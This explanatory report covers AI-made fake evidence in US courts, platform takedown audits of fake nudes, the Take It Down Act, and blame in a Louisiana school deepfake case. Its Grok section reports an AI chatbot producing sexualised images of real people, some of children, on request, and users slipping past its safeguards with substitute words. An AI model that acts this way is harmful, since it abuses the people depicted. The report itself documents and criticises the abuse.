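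Kolakowski came to suspect nine exhibits, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). In the two videos, the speaker's face barely moved, the voice was monotone, the footage looped, and the mouth did not match the words. The plaintiffs also submitted a third video that appeared to show the real Haas, whose accent, gestures and manner of speaking were very different. A doorbell camera picture showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. One plaintiff's explanation involved Apple's AI features, but EDRM points out that these require newer phones and software than the explanation allowed for.

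In September 2025 Kolakowski dismissed the lawsuit. She considered a fine too light and a referral for prosecution too severe, according to PilieroMazza's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference*. In November she refused to reconsider the dismissal.

The judge could catch these fakes by eye because they were crude and she had a genuine video for comparison. Daniel Capra, a law professor who drafts proposals for the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, called the fake video "one of the worst deepfakes ever" in a memo published in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The judge also suspected other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. She would probably have suspected a better fake too, but been unable to test it.

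### What a proper check involves

Capra's memo quotes Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner who has found that the most dependable method is to examine the device that made a recording. A genuine photograph usually sits among others in the phone's camera roll, with matching timestamps and records of the app that created it. A single file sent by email has none of this context. Examining the device can still fail, because someone can photograph an AI image on a screen and the phone will record it as a new picture.

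Detection software is cheaper, but it is less reliable on real-world material than in laboratory tests. Its false alarms matter more when fakes are rare. Suppose 1% of recordings are fake, and a program flags 90% of the fakes and 10% of the genuine recordings. Of every 1,000 recordings, it would flag 9 fakes and 99 genuine ones, so about 92% of the flagged recordings would be genuine.

Prosecutors face the same difficulty when making a deepfake is itself the crime. In September 2026, a New Hampshire jury acquitted an influencer in the state's first deepfake prosecution. In *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, Sandle (2026) takes the verdict as a sign of how hard it is to prove that AI made something, although juries acquit for many reasons.

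### Why a recording gets in so easily

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. The judge does not have to believe it is genuine. Testimony from a witness who recognises the speaker's voice can be enough, and the other side can then try to persuade the jury that the recording is fake.

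The bar for authenticating evidence is low because deciding disputed facts is the jury's job, and requiring fuller proof for every photograph would make trials slower and more expensive. This standard worked fairly well when a convincing forgery took skill. Voice cloning makes it less reliable because a good clone can fool someone who knows the speaker.

In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 case in Virginia, the plaintiff offered a recorded phone call that the defendant said was a deepfake. After a hearing, the court accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice had identified it. The court may well have been right, but the witness could have identified a good clone just as confidently.

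### The two proposed rules

The evidence committee has drafted one rule for deepfakes and another, proposed Rule 707, for material that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a program's finding that two artworks are similar. A party that offers such material without an expert witness would have to show that the material meets the reliability standards for expert testimony. The May 2026 draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system to the judge.

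Draft Rule 901(c) applies when one side claims that the other side's evidence is an AI fake. The challenger must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated the item. The party offering it must then convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a disputed recording is real. Under the present rule, the judge would still have to admit it if a reasonable jury could believe the witness who vouches for it. Under the draft rule, the judge would exclude it.

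*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the committee's reasons for waiting. Few courts have had to deal with deepfakes. Some members thought judges could handle them as they have long handled forgeries, and noted that offering fake evidence is already a crime. The Justice Department feared a special rule would invite more challenges and force the government to hire experts routinely.

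Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, also asked how a challenger could pass the first step if good fakes are undetectable. Capra replied that the file's origin or its place among other files on a device might reveal the fake. That helps only a party who can obtain the device and pay someone to examine it. The draft would raise the standard for accepting a disputed recording but wouldn't pay for an expert, so courts like Kolakowski's would still lack capacity.

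The best argument for acting early is that federal rules take years to change. Even if the committee had published Rule 901(c) for comment in summer 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028. Supporters also argued that state courts, where fakes may appear first, often copy the federal rules. The committee still held the draft back in May, which probably moves the earliest date to December 2029.

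Rule 707 is also on hold. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, 27 opposed the rule, 27 supported it with changes and 3 supported it as written. In June the evidence committee's parent committee sent it back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The evidence committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. As of early December 2026, neither rule was in force.

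### Calling real evidence fake

A court that worries too much about deepfakes can reject a genuine recording. Lawyers call the advantage this gives a dishonest party the "liar's dividend". It grows as deepfakes become better known, because a damaging video becomes easier to dismiss as fake.

In an Iowa case, *State v. Amyda*, a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that had made the video, and the defence argued that it could be a deepfake. The jury convicted him, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction on 9 October 2026 because the defence had offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). If prosecutors needed the original device to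 use a video, a guilty defendant could benefit from getting rid of it.

A claim that evidence is fake can influence a jury even when nothing supports it. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a 2021 case in New York, the defence lawyer told jurors without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, though nobody can know whether the jurors believed the lawyer. The judge later considered the trial unfair and threw out the result.

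Many judges already require some evidence before a challenge can proceed, which is a sensible protection. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes similar new guidance, which tells Canadian judges neither to accept a deepfake claim merely because the technology exists nor to dismiss it out of hand. Requiring evidence can disadvantage an innocent defendant who faces a skilful fake, because they may have nothing to offer at first except a denial.

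### Few fakes, or few that anyone catches?

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked trial judges whether any litigant had challenged a video, photograph or recording as a deepfake. Of the 931 who responded, 15 said yes. Details published by U.S. Courts suggest a total of about 24 to 28 challenges in 2024 and 2025. The researchers could trace four of the cases, and no court ruled in any of them on whether AI had made the evidence. One of the four involved an enlarged clip of a genuine video.

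These figures show that deepfake challenges are rare in federal courts, but they are a much weaker guide to how often deepfakes are submitted, because a fake that fools everyone is never challenged. The survey question also covered only challenges by litigants, so it could miss cases where the judge became suspicious first, as in *Mendones*. And the survey left out state courts, which hear nearly all divorce and custody disputes.

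*United States v. Hernandez* shows how fabricated evidence can go unrecorded. An informant gave federal prosecutors false audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person. The government later dropped the charges against that person without explanation, and the details came out only when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The court records described by the researchers don't establish that AI made the evidence, but an AI fake could go unrecorded in the same way.

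The roughly 2,200 cases in Charlotin's database don't show whether courts are missing fake recordings either. Most people who file an invented citation have probably trusted a chatbot by mistake, while someone who submits a fake video usually means to deceive and risks prosecution. Fake recordings should therefore be much rarer than fake citations, even if courts caught both equally well. Deliberate deepfakes are probably still uncommon in federal trials. That is much less certain in family and small-claims courts, where the parties often have no lawyer and can seldom afford an expert.

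A random audit would give better evidence than another count of challenges. Courts could pay examiners to inspect a sample of recordings along with the devices that made them. If they examined 300 and found no fakes, the true share of fakes that an examiner can recognise would very likely be below 1%. Researchers could separately measure how many fakes judges catch by mixing known ones into mock hearings. Auditing citations would be far cheaper, since a computer could look up every case cited in a random sample of filings.

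## How quickly do platforms remove AI-made abuse?

A platform that hosts a fake nude has little time to limit its spread, because most people who will ever see a post see it early. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites research that online content peaks within 30 hours. If a victim finds the image a week later, removal can't undo those early views, but it still keeps the image from new viewers, such as a future employer.

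### From report to removal

A platform's trust and safety team writes and enforces its rules on abuse. Someone who reports an image usually picks a category from a menu, which determines which queue the report joins and what proof the platform asks for. Software then compares the image with lists of known abuse images. If it finds no match, a moderator may check whether the image breaks the rules. If the image does, the platform removes it and may suspend the account that posted it. The poster can often appeal, and on some platforms the person who reported the image can too.

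Human review is especially hard for sexual images of adults. Li and colleagues point out that CSAM should never appear on a platform, whereas images shared without consent appear alongside adult material that people posted willingly. X, formerly Twitter, allows consensual nudity. A moderator there can tell that a picture is sexual, but not whether the person in it agreed or, with a fake, whether that person exists. Often the only evidence is the word of the person who reported the picture.

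### Why matching misses a new image

The simplest kind of hash, or digital fingerprint, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look similar. A basic version shrinks a picture to 64 grey squares and records each as a one or a zero, depending on whether it is lighter or darker than average. A resized copy's hash might differ from the original's in two or three places, while an unrelated picture's would differ in about 32. The software counts two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in fewer than a set number of places, such as ten.

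As with newly generated CSAM, the first copy of a new fake matches nothing on the list, even if the list already includes the photograph used to make it. Even after a platform blocks that fake, a second one of the same woman in another pose will probably be too different to match.

People can also edit a known image until it no longer matches. A looser cut-off would catch more of these edits, but also more innocent pictures. Suppose the list held a million images and unrelated pictures had hashes of 64 random ones and zeros. If up to ten differences counted as a match, about one innocent upload in 100 would match something on the list. If up to 12 did, about one in five would. Real systems use longer hashes and make far fewer mistakes, but the same trade-off applies.

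Hash matching becomes useful once somebody has reported a fake. The platform can then block later uploads of it and share the hash with other companies through StopNCII, a service for adults, or NCMEC's similar service for images of minors.

To catch a new fake before anyone reports it, a platform needs software that judges what a picture shows. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, used an AI model to look for sexualised images of real people among pictures that Grok, X's chatbot, had made at users' request. The model flagged 2,643 conversations, but the count after human annotation was about 1,500. If the difference was all false alarms, more than 40% of the flags were wrong. The model also had the advantage of reading the request that produced the picture, which a moderator often can't see.

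### Fifty fake nudes on X

In 2024, Li and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Michigan, ran the best test of how a platform treats reports. They generated nude images of five women who do not exist and posted each image ten times on X, using ten new accounts. They reported 25 of the 50 posts as copyright infringement and the other 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity, then tracked the posts for three weeks.

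| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | about 13 to 25 hours, average 20.3 | none removed in 21 days |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |
| Proof particular to the form | street address, link to the original, legal statement | official ID |

The team took care not to harm anyone. They used reverse-image searches and a facial-recognition service to check that the faces did not resemble real people. They did not promote the posts, which averaged about eight views each. They chose X over Reddit partly because Reddit's volunteer moderators would have had to look at the images. The university's review board decided that the study was outside its remit because it involved no human subjects. Li and colleagues cite this decision as a limitation of relying on such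 boards.

X removed all the copies of a given woman's image within minutes of each other, so the 25 copyright reports were closer to five separate decisions. Counting each woman as one case, X removed the images in all five copyright cases and in none of the five others. Even with so few cases, a split this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the type of report made no difference.

More seriously, the two kinds of report differed in more than their legal basis. The nudity form asked for an official ID, and a fictional woman can't have a genuine one, so X may have had a reason to set those reports aside. The posts also carried hashtags such as "#porn", which could have made them look like ordinary adult content. X might have treated real victims better, since they have an ID and their images may attract more attention. But X did not reply to the nudity reports at all. If it doubted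 a reporter's identity, it could have asked for more information, as it did in a trial run when the team filed a copyright notice that was too short.

### Why staffing is a poor explanation

X had enough staff or software to process copyright notices, of which it received more than 150,000 a year. If each takes ten minutes, that is 25,000 hours of work, or about 14 full-time employees. X could presumably have afforded a similar team for intimate images. If the nudity queue was badly understaffed while the copyright queue was not, that would still reflect the priorities of X's managers, who decide how to divide the staff.

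X's own policy already banned sexual deepfakes and called for the permanent suspension of people who posted them. But X faced less legal risk for ignoring reports of intimate images than for ignoring copyright notices. Under US copyright law, a platform that ignores a valid notice can become liable for its user's infringement, while another law, Section 230, largely shielded platforms from liability for intimate images that users posted. The audit therefore suggests that the problem was weak incentives more than a lack of capacity.

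Copyright notices are also easier to judge, because a moderator can check that the form is complete without working out whether the person shown consented. This could explain some of the difference in speed, but it hardly explains three weeks without a response.

Copyright is still a poor remedy for most deepfake victims. The person who takes a photograph normally owns the copyright, so a woman may own the selfie that someone fed into a nudify app, but she did not make the fake. X also gives the name and address on a copyright notice to the user who posted the image, who may be her harasser.

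Li, the audit's lead author, says in an interview in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The audit supports this for X in 2024, but it covered only one company, and others may act without legal pressure. Meta, for example, told Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, that it was the first company to use hashes to find copies of known intimate images of adults, and it did so without a law requiring it.

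### What the Take It Down Act requires

The Take It Down Act creates a legal process for removing intimate images, much like the one for copyright. Its criminal ban on publishing such images, real or fake, took effect when President Trump signed the act in May 2025, and platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the platforms' duties.

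The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers websites, apps and other services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, including social media, messaging and gaming platforms. It also covers sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, write that the "mainly a forum" test seems to apply to each service separately, so a company with a different main business could be covered if it also runs a forum.

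A valid request has four parts, which the law firm Orrick lists in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026):

- the signature of the person shown or of someone authorised to act for them
- enough information to find the image
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual
- contact details

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Victims don't have to report each copy, according to the FTC's guidance. This addresses a problem Li and colleagues noticed in their trial runs, when X removed a reported image but left up duplicates, even on the same account. The requirement to remove copies doesn't cover a second, slightly different fake. Orrick adds that nobody yet knows what "reasonable efforts" means.

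Each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088. X ignored the 25 nudity reports in 2024. If it ignored 25 valid requests today and a court counted each one as a violation, it could owe up to about $1.3 million.

A limit of 48 hours on every request is much harder to meet than an average of 48 hours. In the simple queue model from the start of this report, a team that averages 48 hours would miss the deadline on 37% of its requests. To miss it on only 1%, the team would have to average about ten hours. The audit suggests that X can meet such a limit, since its copyright removals averaged 20 hours and none took more than 25. Those times varied much less than they would in the model.

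### Enforcement so far

Indicator checked 16 platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found that all except Apple's App Store had some kind of reporting process by the deadline. Some of these processes were hard to find or use. Bluesky put deepfakes under "Adult content" and seemed to require an account, although the FTC's guidance says that platforms should accept requests from people without one. The checks showed only that the forms existed, not whether platforms acted on the reports. X already had a form when it ignored the researchers' reports in 2024.

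In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sent reminders to major platforms. The FTC (2026) named 15 recipients, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X. On 19 May, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints and said that it was actively monitoring compliance. The next day it sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, because they appeared to have no process for removing images from their sites. According to the FTC's template, these letters are not a formal finding of a violation. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published on 23 September, the FTC again asked victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline.

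By early December 2026, there was no sign that the FTC had sued or fined a platform under the Act. That could mean platforms are complying, or that investigations take longer than six months. Criminal enforcement has moved faster. According to Orrick, federal prosecutors in New York announced the arrest of two people under the Act around the time the platform duties began. In June, the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports.

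There also seem to be no public figures on how many requests platforms have received under the Act or how many they met within 48 hours, and the Act doesn't require platforms to publish them. The FTC recommends giving every request a number so that victims can track it, and platforms that do this could easily calculate their response times. Researchers could repeat the Michigan audit. If X now removed intimate images about as fast as it removed copyrighted ones, that would be strong evidence that incentives had been the main obstacle.

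### Will platforms remove too much?

Riana Pfefferkorn, who led the Stanford study of schools, told Indicator that the Act encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". The deadline is short and the fines are large. According to Mondaq, the Act also protects platforms from liability for removing lawful material in good faith if it reasonably appeared to be covered. Pfefferkorn worries most about false removal requests against trans people, sex workers who post their own images, and political speech that the government dislikes.

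A rough calculation supports the concern. Suppose a moderator thinks a request has a 1% chance of being valid, and the platform has a 1% chance of being fined if it refuses a valid request. Refusing then has an expected cost of about $5, more than most individual posts earn in advertising. A platform that cared only about money would remove the post without investigating.

Supporters can reply that leaving up a fake nude does more harm than wrongly removing a lawful picture, because a platform can restore the picture but nobody can recall the fake once people have copied it. A removal request also needs a signature and contact details, which should deter some pranksters. These are good reasons to remove an image first when the case is unclear, but weaker reasons to leave the poster without a remedy. Copyright law makes people confirm parts of a notice under penalty of perjury and gives the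 poster a formal way to contest it. The Take It Down Act requires a statement of good faith instead and provides no appeal. Congress could add an appeal without slowing the first removal.

Nobody knows how often wrongful removals happen. Li, whose audit helped make the case for a removal law, also told Hindi that fast removals risk collateral damage. Counting the posts that platforms restore after an appeal would give a rough estimate, but it would miss wrongful removals that nobody appealed.

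Pfefferkorn also expects enforcement to depend on politics, with platforms close to the administration, particularly X, facing few consequences. If so, the Act would put the least pressure on the company that did worst in the only audit.

### When the platform's own tool makes the image

In December 2025, xAI gave its chatbot, Grok, the ability to edit images. Users could reply to someone's photograph on X and ask Grok to undress the person, and Grok posted the result in the same thread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated millions of sexualised images of real people in the following weeks, including some of children.

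Fontana and colleagues explain that someone who wanted a fake nude used to have to find a tool, get a photograph of the victim, generate the image privately and post it somewhere. On X, a single public request to Grok replaced all these steps. Moderators who need 20 hours to remove an image can't keep up with a chatbot that makes another in seconds, so the only fast response was to stop Grok from complying.

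Elon Musk, who owns X, at first joined in, asking Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and calling the result "perfect", according to Techdirt. As reports about images of children spread, he said that people who used Grok in this way would "suffer consequences". X also limited image generation to paying users. Lefkowitz (2026), whose audit of 43 incidents Fontana and colleagues summarise, argues that this made money from the feature without addressing the risk.

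The abuse continued for months. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok. About 51,000 of them included an image Grok had made. In about 3% of the image conversations the researchers could analyse, Grok produced a sexualised picture of a real person without consent. That was about 40 a day, and the sample covered only part of Grok's public activity. The share may have been higher, because the images in another 1,436 conversations could no longer be retrieved, and X or its users may have deleted some of them for being abusive. If all 1,436 conversations had contained such images, the share would be nearly 6%.

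The 3% figure shows that X still had no adequate safeguard about three months after the feature appeared. It can't be used to measure how far the abuse had fallen since January, because the earlier estimate counted images and used a different method. The victims were mostly women, and 23% were private individuals rather than public figures.

A shortage of moderators can't explain this delay, because xAI controlled the tool and could have switched off image editing until it worked safely. Abusive requests can be difficult to recognise, since Lefkowitz found that people used substitute words to get past the safeguards. But many requests were blunt, with users asking Grok to remove clothing or show more nudity in 42% of the abusive conversations.

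The Take It Down Act would have helped only some of the victims, even if its platform duties had applied in January. It covers nudity and sexual acts, so it probably doesn't cover a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini. More than half of the abusive conversations in the sample involved a request for a sexualised outfit.

In early 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, citing the risk of sexual deepfakes and possible child abuse material. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also began investigating X around the same time, according to a news report listed in *It Takes a Forum* (2026). Such investigations can lead to large fines, but they do not remove images while they are under way.

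In the United States, police have arrested several people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC. Victims have sued xAI, and xAI has sued one of its users. Techdirt reports that xAI has also gone to court to block a Minnesota ban on nudification technology.

### Large platforms and small ones

The Digital Services Act makes platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU publish how many human moderators they have for each official EU language. These counts can show that a language has hardly any moderators, but they are a poor guide to how quickly a platform removes intimate images. They include moderators who check advertisements as well as those who review fake nudes, and a company with good matching software may need fewer people. In the X audit, the company removed every image reported through one channel and none reported through the other,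 a difference no one could have predicted from a company-wide headcount.

The number of moderators at a large platform is mostly a matter of choice. If a platform receives 10,000 removal requests a day and each takes six minutes to review, it needs 1,000 hours of work a day, or about 175 full-time moderators to cover all seven days of the week. A company the size of Meta can easily pay for that.

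Small platforms are more likely to lack capacity. The EU exempts most companies with fewer than 50 employees from its transparency reports, so little is known publicly about how they moderate content. The Take It Down Act gives them the same 48 hours as everyone else. If a victim sends a request to a hobby forum at six on a Friday evening, the one volunteer who runs it may not see the request before the deadline at six on Sunday. One fine of $53,088 could close such a forum, so its owner has a strong incentive to comply but may lack the means. Shared hash lists would help with known images. For new ones, the cheapest protection is probably to hide any reported image automatically until somebody can look at it, although this makes false requests more effective.

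The operators of some small sites don't want to remove abusive images, because those images attract their users. Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), cited by Fontana and colleagues, followed three forums where people made sexual deepfakes and found that a new US regulation did not suppress activity on them. A removal deadline is hard to enforce against a site whose owner is anonymous or abroad.

Victims therefore have to keep searching for their images even after the large platforms have acted. Li told Hindi that they still have to report each image they find, check that it is gone, and start again when it appears on another site. An adult can reduce this work by registering the image with StopNCII, but only companies that use StopNCII's hashes will block the image.

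## Who is blamed when the response fails?

A removal request works only if somebody can say where the image is. In August 2025, several girls at Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux, Louisiana, had heard about fake nudes of themselves only from boys at school. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025), in an Associated Press story that Fortune republished, describe what happened next, partly from testimony at a school disciplinary hearing.

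At about 7 a.m. on 26 August, a 13-year-old girl went with two friends to the guidance counsellor to support them. She did not yet know that there were images of her too. The girls accused a classmate and two students from other schools of making the pictures and sharing them on Snapchat, an app that deletes messages seconds after someone views them. Staff questioned students, but nobody took responsibility. The sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing. More girls came forward during the day. In the afternoon, the 13-year-old asked the counsellor if she could call her father and, by her account, was refused.

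The principal checked again at 2 p.m. and still knew of no pictures. About 15 minutes later, the girl boarded the school bus and found that the boy she had accused was showing the images to a friend. A photograph taken on the bus supports her account, and the superintendent later said that the bus video showed at least six students circulating the images. She slapped the boy, hit him again and asked, "Why am I the only one doing this?" Two classmates also hit him, and then she climbed over a seat to punch and stomp on him. Someone posted a video of the fight on Facebook. The district and the sheriff said that most people there were outraged and wanted the school to punish those who had fought.

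The district sent the girl to an alternative school and moved to expel her for 89 school days. Meanwhile, SAN's *How deepfake nudes of a Louisiana teen led to her expulsion* reports that detectives investigating the fight searched students' phones and found AI-generated nudes of eight pupils and two adults. On 15 September, the day of the girl's hearing, they charged one boy with ten counts of unlawfully disseminating AI-made images. The panel expelled her anyway. The sheriff's office charged a second boy in December but brought no charges against the girl, citing the "totality of the circumstances".

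On 5 November the school board heard her appeal and let her return at once. She had been away for more than ten weeks, had become depressed and had fallen behind in her work. She remained on probation until late January and could not take part in sports or dances. Her family told News Talk 96.5 KPEL that the expulsion stayed on her record. Her lawyers said they would sue the district in federal court, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign that they had.

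The district and the sheriff deny that the school ignored the girls. In a joint statement quoted in CBS News' *Louisiana dad speaks out after students allegedly shared "extremely explicit" deepfake*, they said staff began investigating immediately, interviewed several students and contacted parents. The superintendent said the district had followed its protocols, and told the board that people can be "both victims and perpetrators". The family's lawyer says the accused boy moved to another school without being suspended or expelled. The district says privacy law prevents it from discussing his record, so outsiders can't check the lawyer's claim.

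### Why the fight was easier to punish

By that evening the school had a video of the fight, a familiar kind of misconduct to punish, but its only evidence of the images was what pupils had said. The district's cyberbullying curriculum dated from 2018, and its guidance on AI was mainly about schoolwork. Louisiana had made it a crime in 2024 to spread AI-generated nudes in order to harass someone, but detectives needed three weeks to bring the first charge, and by then the girl was already at the alternative school.

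At the hearing, the girl's lawyer asked why the deputy had not checked the boy's phone and why the school had let him ride the same bus. "Kids lie a lot," the principal replied, adding that no pictures had turned up by 2 p.m. But a failed search of Snapchat is weak evidence that no picture exists. If staff had started the day thinking there was a 70% chance that the girls were right, and such a search would find a real image one time in ten, finding nothing should have lowered their estimate only to about 68%. Each additional girl who came forward should have raised it.

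Searching the phone was a harder problem than the lawyer's question implies. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *New Jersey v. T.L.O.*, school staff can search a pupil's belongings on reasonable suspicion, while police normally need a warrant to search a phone. Neither rule clearly covers a deputy who works in a school. Staff elsewhere have been just as unsure. At Radnor High School in Pennsylvania, a mother told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the principal had called it the boys' word against her daughter's and said the school had no authority over pupils' phones. The district says it contacted the police and child welfare authorities the same day it spoke with the families. Contacting the police is sensible when an image is missing, because detectives, unlike school counsellors, can apply for a warrant.

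The Louisiana school could also have done more without deciding who was telling the truth. It could have let the girl call her father and put her and the boy on different buses without punishing anyone. Those steps would probably have prevented the fight. Federal rules under Title IX, the sex-discrimination law, allow schools to offer such "supportive measures" before they have proved anything.

### Moral crumple zones

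In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame, even if they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, that person absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, and public accounts focused on those. Elish argues that the design of the cockpit and years of reliance on automation had made such mistakes more likely.

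Unlike a pilot, a school counsellor is not asked to supervise the technology, but the idea still explains part of what happened in Lafourche Parish. Staff there could not control the nudify app, Snapchat's deletion of messages or the age of the district's training materials, but they were the people parents and reporters could find. Hollingsworth and Brook name the principal, the superintendent and a board member, but not the app that made the images.

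Police officers face the same risk. A detective responsible for 2,000 reports a year can't investigate them all. If a child in a neglected report comes to harm, the detective can be blamed because their name is on the file, even though someone else decided how many detectives to hire. In the courts, the two judges who withdrew faulty rulings in 2025 attributed the errors to an intern and a law clerk, though neither ruling had gone through the usual review. Georgetown Law makes a similar argument when it objects to blaming self-represented litigants.

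But Elish's idea can also excuse people who did have control. The Lafourche staff could decide who rode which bus, even though they could not make Snapchat keep its messages. A lawyer who files invented citations can usually check them.

A lawsuit against the Davis School District in Utah alleges a much clearer failure. Two former Syracuse High School students, both now 20, sued in October 2026, and no court has ruled on their allegations. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026), one of them says she learned in 2023 that boys were sharing nude photographs she had taken of herself at 14. She says she gave the school a picture of the group chat that showed the boys' screen names. The other says she reported Instagram posts that targeted her. The suit alleges that the principal told the first girl and her parents not to "ruin these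 boys' lives", that neither girl received any resources, and that the posts continued for months. Cedar News' *Federal lawsuit accuses Davis School District of ignoring sexual harassment* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges administrators told the boys to delete their social media accounts. If so, evidence may have been destroyed.

The first student's photographs were real, so the novelty of deepfakes can't explain how the school responded to her. She says she also brought the kind of evidence the Louisiana girls lacked, and her lawyer says the district already had written policies for such reports. If a court accepts all this, the school knew what to do and could have done it, and the most likely explanation is that it expected to lose little by doing nothing.

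The students' claim falls under Title IX, according to KSL's *Former Syracuse students sue school district over alleged sexual harassment*. Such claims are hard to win because the Supreme Court held in 1999, in a case about a Georgia school, that a district owes damages for harassment between students only if officials knew of it and showed "deliberate indifference", which requires more than carelessness. A same-day inquiry like the one in Lafourche, even a poor one, would be a strong defence, while months of inaction would come much closer to meeting the standard.

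### Three tests that give different answers

People who disagree about blame are often using different tests of responsibility. One test is who caused the harm, which for a fake nude is first of all the pupil who made it. Another is who had a duty to respond, which in a school case is usually the school. A third comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The loss should therefore fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if someone else behaved worse.

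| | Caused the harm? | Had a duty to respond? | Could have prevented it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil who made the image | Yes, on purpose | Had a duty not to make or share it | Yes, by not making it, but threats of punishment may not deter a child |
| School | No, but may have prolonged it | Yes, once someone told it | Could limit the damage, rarely stop the first image |
| Platform | Helped it spread | Since May 2026, after a valid request | Yes for known copies, rarely for a new private message |
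| Nudify app maker | Supplied a tool made for the purpose | In few places | Yes, by refusing to undress people |
| Developer of the underlying AI model | Only indirectly | In few places | Depends on whether it still controls the model |

The table covers each party separately, but their duties depend on one another. Even if the Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline had applied in August 2025, it would not have helped the Louisiana girls that day. A valid removal request has to include enough information to find the image, and the girls had never seen it. Snapchat would have had no duty to act until someone found a copy, and the adults at school were the ones looking.

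Taken literally, Calabresi's test also picks out the pupil, who could have avoided the harm at no cost. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined it in 1972 to pick the party best placed to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. A 13-year-old showing off on a bus probably won't do that, but a company can before it releases a product.

A rough comparison shows why the app maker can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. The United States has more than three million public-school teachers, so an hour of training for each, at $40 an hour, would cost over $120 million. If making one popular app block requests to undress people cost $1 million, that money would prevent a tenth of the app's fake nudes even if nine in ten of its users switched to another app. Teacher training mostly helps after an image exists. It is still worth paying for, because some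 pupils will always find a tool, but it is an expensive substitute for blocking these requests in the app. If an app makes only fake nudes, blocking them would end the business, which would harm only its owners.

The companies that sell or host the app may also be well placed to prevent the harm. 404 Media reports that a boy in the Radnor case allegedly spent $250 on an app from Apple's App Store and used it to make sexual images of five classmates. Apple reviews apps before selling them, so it had a chance to stop this one before any school was involved. That would have been easier if the app advertised what it could do than if it passed for an ordinary video editor.

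It is hardest to decide how much to blame the developer of the underlying model. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, as Grok does, the developer can block abusive requests at any time. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download can't do this, since users can remove its safeguards. It could have kept sexual images out of the training data, but that also makes the model less useful to people with lawful uses for it, and someone else may be able to restore its ability to make such images.

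### What Louisiana's legislators chose

Louisiana passed several laws in 2026 on AI-made sexual images. The main one, Act 782, was a response to the Lafourche case, according to Phelps Dunbar's *Louisiana Targets AI Use in Political Communications and Digital Content* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Act mostly applies the first test, who caused the harm. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 782* (2026), anyone who knowingly possesses an AI-made nude of a recognisable person under 17 can go to prison for up to five years, but offenders under 14 go through the juvenile system. The new possession offence exempts online services that someone else used to break the law.

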